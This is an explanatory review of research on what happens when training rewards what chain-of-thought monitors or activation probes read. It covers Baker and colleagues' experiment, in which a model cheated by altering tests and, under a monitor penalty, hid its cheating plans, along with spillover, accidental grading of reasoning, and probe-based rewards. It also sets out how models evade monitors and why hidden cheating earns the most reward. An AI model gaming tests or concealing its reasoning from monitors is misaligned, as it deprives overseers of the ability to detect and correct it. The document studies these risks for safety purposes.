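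The translator's solutions generally became shorter and more structured over eight rounds, but Kim and Lee did not test whether people found them easier to check, so it is unclear how much more legible they became. A shorter solution can also leave out an important step, as one of their examples shows. A library lent 42 books yesterday and three times as many today, and the task is to find the total. The solver correctly calculated 3 × 42 = 126, added 42 and answered 168. The final translator wrote down 42 and 126 and answered 168 without showing the addition. The sneaky translator wrote the same two numbers but answered 126. A reader can easily supply the missing sum here, but in a harder problem the missing step might be the one that most needs checking.

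Kim and Lee call a translation faithful if it ends with the same answer as the solver, which 99.8% of the test translations did. This is a much weaker condition than describing what the solver computed. The translator is prompted to use the same reasoning, but its reward depends only on the answer and how convincing the solution is. If the solver had noticed that the total was four times yesterday's number and calculated 4 × 42, a translation that added 42 and 126 would still be correct and easy to check, although it used a different method.

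The difference doesn't matter to someone who only wants the right answer, because a proof's validity doesn't depend on how the solver found the result, but it could matter a great deal to a monitor. If the solver had copied 168 from an answer key left in the prompt, the translator could still write a sound calculation, and a monitor that read only the translation would miss the copying. To catch it, the monitor would have to read the solver's original work, which is under no pressure to be legible. In this respect, the method resembles relocation, because the solver keeps its ability and the illegible reasoning stays in a text that the checker doesn't read.

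OpenAI's intervention evaluations could test how much of the solver's method the translation preserves. Researchers could give the solver a hint that changes its answer, then see whether a monitor can detect the hint's influence as well from the translation as from the solver's own text. They could also give the translator two solutions that reach the same answer by different methods. If it wrote nearly the same proof for both, the proof would help in checking the answer but reveal little about how the solver found it.

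## What happens when training rewards what a monitor reads?

A developer who finds plans to cheat in a model's reasoning may want to train the model not to write them. Penalizing the plans might prevent the cheating if cheating usually begins with a written plan. But the model might instead keep cheating without writing the plan, which would leave the developer with less evidence of the cheating.

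### An experiment with coding tasks

In March 2025, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues reported in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* what happened when OpenAI's training rewarded what a monitor read. They first measured how much a model's reasoning helped the monitor. During training on coding tasks, one of OpenAI's most advanced models had found two ways to pass the automatic tests on nearly any task without doing the work. GPT-4o, a weaker model, caught 95% of these cases when it read the reasoning as well as the actions, and 60% when it saw only actions and final outputs. This percentage is the monitor's recall, or true positive rate.

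For the training experiment, the researchers used a less advanced model and made cheating easy to measure. They told the model not to change the tests but left it able to do so. A solution counted as cheating if it passed all the tests as the model left them but failed at least one after the researchers restored the original tests. This measure misses other kinds of cheating, so the true rate could be higher.

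The paper compares two training runs. In the baseline run, the model earned its reward by passing all the tests. In the other, it also had to avoid being flagged by a GPT-4o monitor that read its reasoning but not its actions. The monitor did not change during training. The paper plots the cheating rates but does not give the numbers.

| | Baseline | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine solutions | Fewer | More, throughout training |
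| Cheating | Rose steadily | Lower overall, but still at a significant rate |
| Monitor's recall | Close to 100% from about halfway | Fell to nearly zero |

The penalty improved the model's behaviour, but it reduced the monitor's ability to detect cheating far more. Suppose the baseline model cheats in 600 of 1,000 attempts and the monitor catches 98% of them, while the penalized model cheats in 300 and the monitor catches 2%. The number of correct alarms falls from 588 to 6. A developer who couldn't restore the original tests might conclude from the alarms that cheating had fallen by 99%, when it had only halved.

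### Why the text changes more easily than the behaviour

A genuine solution earned the same reward as cheating that the monitor missed. The invented numbers below illustrate the consequences, assuming a reward of 1 for a successful attempt and 0 for any other.

| What the model does | Chance of passing the tests | Chance that the monitor flags it | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tries to solve the problem | 30% | 0% | 0.30 |
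| Cheats, with reasoning the monitor usually flags | 100% | 95% | 0.05 |
| Cheats, with reasoning the monitor usually misses | 100% | 5% | 0.95 |

Without the penalty, cheating would earn a reward of 1.00 and honest work 0.30. With the penalty, honest work earns more than the kind of cheating the monitor usually flags, so training initially favours honest work. That could explain why light pressure helped. But cheating that the monitor misses earns the most, so if the model produces a few such attempts, further training will tend to make them more common.

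The text is easier to change because altering a test is simple enough to do without a written plan, so the model loses no reward by leaving the plan out. Solving the original problem may take programming skill that the model doesn't have. Baker and colleagues expect more complicated cheating to be harder without explicit reasoning, but they also expect this obstacle to shrink as models improve. GPT-6 Astra's scores without written reasoning suggest that it has already shrunk for some kinds of task.

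The experiment also made concealment unusually easy. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* (2026) cites Josh Levy's objection that the monitor could not see the model's actions. If it had, solving the problem honestly might have been easier than hiding the cheating. Baker and colleagues restricted the monitor deliberately, to isolate the effect of pressure on reasoning, and acknowledge that cheating this simple could go unnoticed only because of the restriction. The result shows that the outcome is possible, but the near-zero recall may not be typical of better monitors.

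### Filtering instead of training

A developer can also use the same monitor to reject finished attempts, without changing the model's weights. Baker and colleagues let each model try a problem until the monitor accepted a solution, up to 32 attempts.

Early in training, the penalized model produced more genuine solutions than the baseline and cheated no more often. About a quarter of the way through, cheating began to rise quickly among the penalized model's accepted solutions. It stayed rare among the baseline model's accepted solutions because the monitor could still detect cheating in that model's reasoning.

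But by the middle of training, the baseline model often produced no acceptable solution in 32 attempts. If each attempt at a problem independently had a 2% chance of being acceptable, all 32 would fail about half the time (0.98³² ≈ 0.52). Filtering therefore has its own monitorability tax, because it requires extra attempts and leaves some problems unanswered.

OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) recommends against putting strong training pressure on the chain of thought. It suggests that companies wanting to show users acceptable reasoning could have a separate model summarize it and leave the original alone. An issue brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, similarly advises against training reasoning to "look nice", all else being equal.

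Removing the monitor from the reward may not remove all pressure on a model to become harder to monitor. Baker and colleagues used the monitor to find flaws in their training tasks, then fixed them. Cheating that the monitor missed was more likely to remain possible and keep earning rewards, so these fixes could slightly favour models that are harder to monitor. The researchers had found no evidence of this effect.

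### Pressure on outputs can spread to reasoning

*Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* (2026) found that training can change a model's reasoning even when the reward depends only on outputs. The researchers call this feedback spillover and trace it to two mechanisms.

A model first writes reasoning z in response to a prompt x, then an output y. In simplified form, reinforcement learning changes its weights in the direction

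R(y) × [∇ log p(z | x) + ∇ log p(y | x, z)],

where R(y) is the reward for the output. The first term in the brackets is the change that would make this reasoning more likely, and the second is the change that would make this output more likely. The reward depends only on y but multiplies both terms. If harmless-looking reasoning tends to come before harmless-looking outputs, training will reinforce that reasoning even though no judge has read it.

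The other mechanism works through shared weights. The same network writes the reasoning and the output, so a change that makes its outputs look better can affect everything it writes, including the reasoning. This could happen even if training gave the reasoning no credit for the output.

Each mechanism has a corresponding remedy. "Reward targeting" stops the penalty on the output from reinforcing or discouraging the reasoning that led to it. If the total reward is R_task + R_output, where R_output is the penalty, the two kinds of text receive different amounts:

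- reasoning: R_task
- output: R_task + R_output

The other remedy, "mind and face", uses one model to write the reasoning and another to write the output, so changing the output model's weights can't directly alter the reasoning.

The researchers tested these remedies on three tasks, averaging each result over ten runs. They chose behaviours meant to be necessary for success and penalized the output for mentioning them.

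| Task | Effect of the output penalty on the reasoning | Both remedies together |
|---|---|---|
| Find an answer stored in a program | Fewer mentions of reading the program | Removed the effect and kept the reward high |
| Factor the derivative of a polynomial | The fully expanded derivative disappeared | Restored most of it with the same reward |
| Answer a question using a hint | Far fewer mentions of the hint | Restored the mentions, but the reward fell nearly to zero |

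In the hint task, each remedy used alone kept the hint visible in the reasoning but lowered the reward. In the other two tasks, the remedies improved monitorability without reducing performance. Using two full models would take more memory than using one.

The polynomial task is the most relevant to whether legibility changes algorithms, although the researchers concede that it isn't an example of concealment. A solver can expand the derivative and then factor it, or use the product rule and never write the expansion. When the expansion disappeared from the text, the model may have switched to the product rule, or it may have still done some of the expansion in its activations. The text alone can't settle which happened, so an experimenter would have to look for the expanded coefficients in the activations and test whether changing them changed the answer.

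These results are also consistent with evidence that reasoning stays visible when a model needs to write it to complete a task. The models left out steps they could do without writing them down, so spillover is more likely to hide reasoning that a model doesn't need to write.

### What happened in released models

Two companies have also trained on reasoning by accident. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* (2026) describes an error that exposed Claude Mythos Preview's reasoning to the reward in about 8% of training episodes. The same error affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Redwood estimates that setting up a process to catch most such mistakes would have taken a couple of person-weeks.

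Redwood said OpenAI deserved credit for apparently avoiding the problem, but OpenAI later found that graders had seen the reasoning in some of its training runs. OpenAI compared graders that saw the reasoning with graders that didn't and found no easily measured difference in the rewards. Its monitorability score also stayed fairly constant during the affected training.

Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* (2026) describes this as moderately strong evidence against a large effect. The reviewer says it removed about 80% of the extra concern they would otherwise have had about deploying the models. But a small effect on a rare behavior could have gone unnoticed. The affected grader scored 1.5% of the training attempts for GPT-5.4 Thinking. If 0.1% of those attempts mentioned a misaligned goal, it would have scored such statements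 in about 15 of every million training attempts. Penalizing those statements could teach the model to leave them out without changing its score on tests about hints or cheating.

The reviewer puts the chance that training suppressed this kind of statement at about 3%. The main difficulty is scale, because even a tiny fraction of a company's reinforcement learning could be more training than most published experiments use. All but one of OpenAI's own experiments with deliberate pressure involved more affected samples than any of the released models. But those experiments tested properties such as how confident the reasoning sounds, and rare statements about goals might change at a different rate.

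Redwood expects training on reasoning to mostly affect what a model tends to write down, and to have less effect on what it needs to write down. If so, a monitor might still catch a harmful plan that requires many written steps, but developers could lose early signs of a tendency that the model doesn't need to write about.

### Using activations as a reward

A model's activations contain information that it doesn't write down, so developers could reward what they find there instead. The usual tool is a probe, a small classifier that researchers train to predict something from the activations, such as whether a statement is false. If researchers simply train a model to stop setting off a probe, the model may learn representations that the probe can't detect.

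Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI* acknowledges this problem but argues that better methods can avoid it. The company proposes using interpretability to find out what each training example would teach a model, then choosing which of those lessons to keep. It aims to specify more than the right outputs without writing the algorithm by hand.

In its example, a model trains on arithmetic written in the style of a pirate and learns both arithmetic and pirate speech. Goodfire breaks the weight update down into features with readable names. Roughly, its measure of how much the example affects feature i is

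average over the text of aᵢ × (dᵢ · g),

where aᵢ is the feature's activation, dᵢ is its direction in the model's activations, and g is the gradient, which describes how changes to the activations would affect the loss. A developer could then keep the changes related to arithmetic and reject those related to pirates.

Deleting the pirate direction from the update doesn't work for long, because the data still reward pirate speech and the model learns another way to represent it. Goodfire calls its alternative principle "not fighting backprop", after backpropagation, the procedure that computes the updates. The company reports that some ways of changing the updates have held up in its experiments so far, but its essay gives few details. Its hallucination experiment provides more evidence.

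### Features as rewards

*Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026) used probes to make Gemma-3-12B-IT state fewer falsehoods. The researchers started with about 20,000 questions that call for long factual answers. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a stronger model with web search, checked the claims in Gemma's answers, and the researchers trained probes to imitate its judgements.

One probe finds individual claims in an answer, and another estimates whether each claim is false. When the second probe flags a claim, Gemma gets a chance to keep it, retract it or correct it. Two more probes judge whether a retraction or correction has dealt with the problem. The reward for each attempt is

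legibility × relevance × probe score.

The original Gemma model judges the legibility and relevance of the text that the model in training produces. The researchers also give this text to a frozen copy of the original and apply the reward probes to that copy's activations, not to those of the model in training.

After 360 training steps, the complete system produced 58% fewer hallucinations than the original model. If the original made 100 false claims, the reduction would break down as follows:

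| Source of the reduction | False claims removed | False claims left |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | – | 100 |
| Training made the model less likely to hallucinate | 10 | 90 |
| Corrections inserted in the answer made later text more accurate | 35 | 55 |
| Corrections and retractions resolved false claims directly | 13 | 42 |

Only 10 of the 58 points came from the trained model by itself. The rest required the probes to keep running while the model answered, and the system chose the best of 32 attempted corrections for each flagged claim. The original model achieved a reduction of roughly 31% with the same monitoring and its own corrections inserted, so much of the benefit didn't depend on reinforcement learning.

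Prasad and colleagues estimate that computing rewards for the first 300 steps cost $3,818 with the probes, compared with about $344,000 with Gemini and web search, the judge that the probes imitated. When choosing among 256 attempts, the probes also led to nearly 15 percentage points more successful interventions than asking Gemma to grade its own corrections in text. Gemma's activations therefore contained information about quality that it could not put into a written score.

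The trained model did about as well as the original on most standard benchmarks, although its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 69.2% to 67.2%. It averaged 63.4 claims per answer, compared with 63.6 before training, so the drop in errors didn't come simply from making fewer claims. Gemini chose the trained model's answer over the original's in about half (50.9%) of 1,000 comparisons.

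The probes still worked on the trained model's own activations. At the chosen threshold, 85% of the claims the monitoring probes flagged were false, and the probes caught 56% of all false claims. The reward probes were about as good at choosing corrections from the trained model's activations as from the frozen copy's, though the researchers ran this comparison with only one random seed. The evaluation used the same grading system that supplied the training labels, so a mistake in that system could have affected both the training and the evaluation. The researchers also checked labels by hand.

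The frozen copy probably matters a great deal, because the probe never reads the internal representations of the model being trained. That model can't raise its reward by changing how it represents a false claim internally, only by changing the text it writes. Text that misleads the frozen copy would still earn a reward. Prasad and colleagues found that learning the intended behaviour was easier than evading the probe in this case, but they acknowledge that further training could change that.

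### The argument for keeping an independent check

Mowshowitz (2025), in *The Most Forbidden Technique*, argues that developers should train only on a model's final output, never on what interpretability tools reveal about how it got there. Developers rely on those tools to detect misbehavior. If training rewards the model for producing good readings, a good reading is no longer much evidence that the model is behaving well.

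*Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* summarizes Matt MacDermott's numerical comparison of training on a test with using it as a check. Suppose 10% of possible training methods produce an aligned model, one that behaves as intended, and a test passes 90% of aligned models and 10% of misaligned ones. Of 1,000 methods, 100 would produce aligned models and 900 would produce misaligned ones, and 90 models from each group would pass. A developer who discards every model that fails therefore has a 50% chance of choosing an aligned one, up from 10% without the test.

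Now suppose the developer trains each model to pass the test, and models can easily learn to pass without becoming aligned. All 1,000 models pass, and the chance is still 10%. This calculation assumes that training has no effect on alignment, whereas the penalty in Baker and colleagues' experiment did reduce cheating. Still, the calculation shows why the same test can be much more valuable if training never uses it. The test would also gradually lose value if the developer repeatedly discarded models and chose new methods, because doing so applies some selection pressure.

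Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, thinks the rule against training on a model's internals is too broad. Developers already train models on imperfect measures of good behaviour, and Nanda sees no fundamental reason to allow training on outputs but forbid training on activations. Some goals, such as doing the right thing for the right reason, may also be easier to specify in terms of a model's internals.

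Nanda adds that interpretability includes more than one tool, so a model that has learned to satisfy one probe might still be readable with a new probe or a different method. Nanda worries more about repeatedly retraining the probe during training, which could push the model away from any representation that a probe can read. Nanda also doubts that interpretability is reliable enough yet to be the final check that its defenders want to protect.

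Bronson Schoen, quoted in the same post, replies that a developer needs some detector that training has not compromised. If training uses only outputs, the developer can still check the reasoning and then the activations, but if it uses the activations too, it's less clear where to look next. Schoen also expects companies to adopt any useful technique unless someone has shown that it causes concealment, which puts the burden of proof on the wrong side.

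Goodfire suggests using different interpretability tools for training and testing. Training needs tools that take little compute, while a test before deployment can use slower and more thorough ones. But Goodfire acknowledges that many current tools share assumptions about how models represent information. A change that defeats the training tool could therefore defeat the testing tool too.

Byrnes's *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* (2026) accepts the argument against straightforward use of these methods in language models, but defends a different design, modelled on the human brain, that keeps beliefs separate from desires. An interpretability tool reads the beliefs and helps determine the reward, but the reward updates only the desires. Training on this reward therefore cannot directly change the beliefs to make the tool misread them.

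In Byrnes's example, people can feel distress because they believe a friend is suffering, even when the friend is far away. Something in the brain must respond to that belief, but the distress doesn't directly change the belief that caused it. Byrnes later added the caveat that if the system happens to form a deceptive plan that the tool misses, the reward can still make that plan more common.

The reward in *Features as Rewards* never changes the frozen copy that the probe reads, so that copy has part of the property Byrnes wants. But the model in training has no separate store of beliefs, and Byrnes's caveat applies to any misleading text it happens to produce. Experiments on this kind of training have had mixed results. *The Obfuscation Atlas* (2026) found that training on a probe for deception can produce either honesty or concealment, depending on the training settings.

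### Is requiring a legible structure any different?

Baker and colleagues penalized the signs of a particular misbehavior. Weight sparsity, modules and concept layers instead restrict all of a model's computation, whether or not it is misbehaving. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* describes a framework from Kaufmann and colleagues at Google DeepMind that helps compare the two approaches. The framework is based on how a reward for the reasoning relates to the reward for the output.

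The rewards conflict if the model can't easily earn both, as when the easiest way to pass a test is to cheat and the monitor penalizes reasoning about cheating. The framework predicts that conflicting rewards make reasoning less monitorable, unrelated rewards leave monitorability unchanged, and rewards that support each other improve it. Kaufmann and colleagues trained models in several settings and found that conflicting rewards did reduce monitorability, but were also hard to optimize. The post suggests that a reward for easy-to-read reasoning may be roughly unrelated to most output rewards, which would make it safer than a penalty for mentioning cheating.

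The same reasoning can apply to a model's internal structure, though Kaufmann and colleagues tested only written reasoning. If a legible arrangement predicts text as well as any other, the prediction loss won't push the model away from it. If it predicts less well, training will favour any part of the model that can recover the lost accuracy without breaking the legibility rule. Concept leakage is one such workaround, and it can occur even when there is no bad behaviour to hide. The measured accuracy gap between a legible model and an ordinary one is therefore a rough guide to how strongly training will favour these workarounds.

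But some structural rules are much harder to satisfy only in appearance. In Gao and colleagues' weight-sparse models, for example, the zeroed weights are zero regardless of what the model writes or how a judge rates it. It is still uncertain whether a network with few connections is also easy to understand.

Baker and colleagues' result therefore provides little evidence about what happens when developers fix a structure in advance and measure its readability separately. The result applies much more directly if developers add the readability measure to the reward. For example, the AI judge's ratings of Steerling's concept names are useful evidence partly because they came after training. If Guide Labs trained the model to raise those ratings, it would need another test to tell whether the names had become more accurate or only more convincing to the judge.
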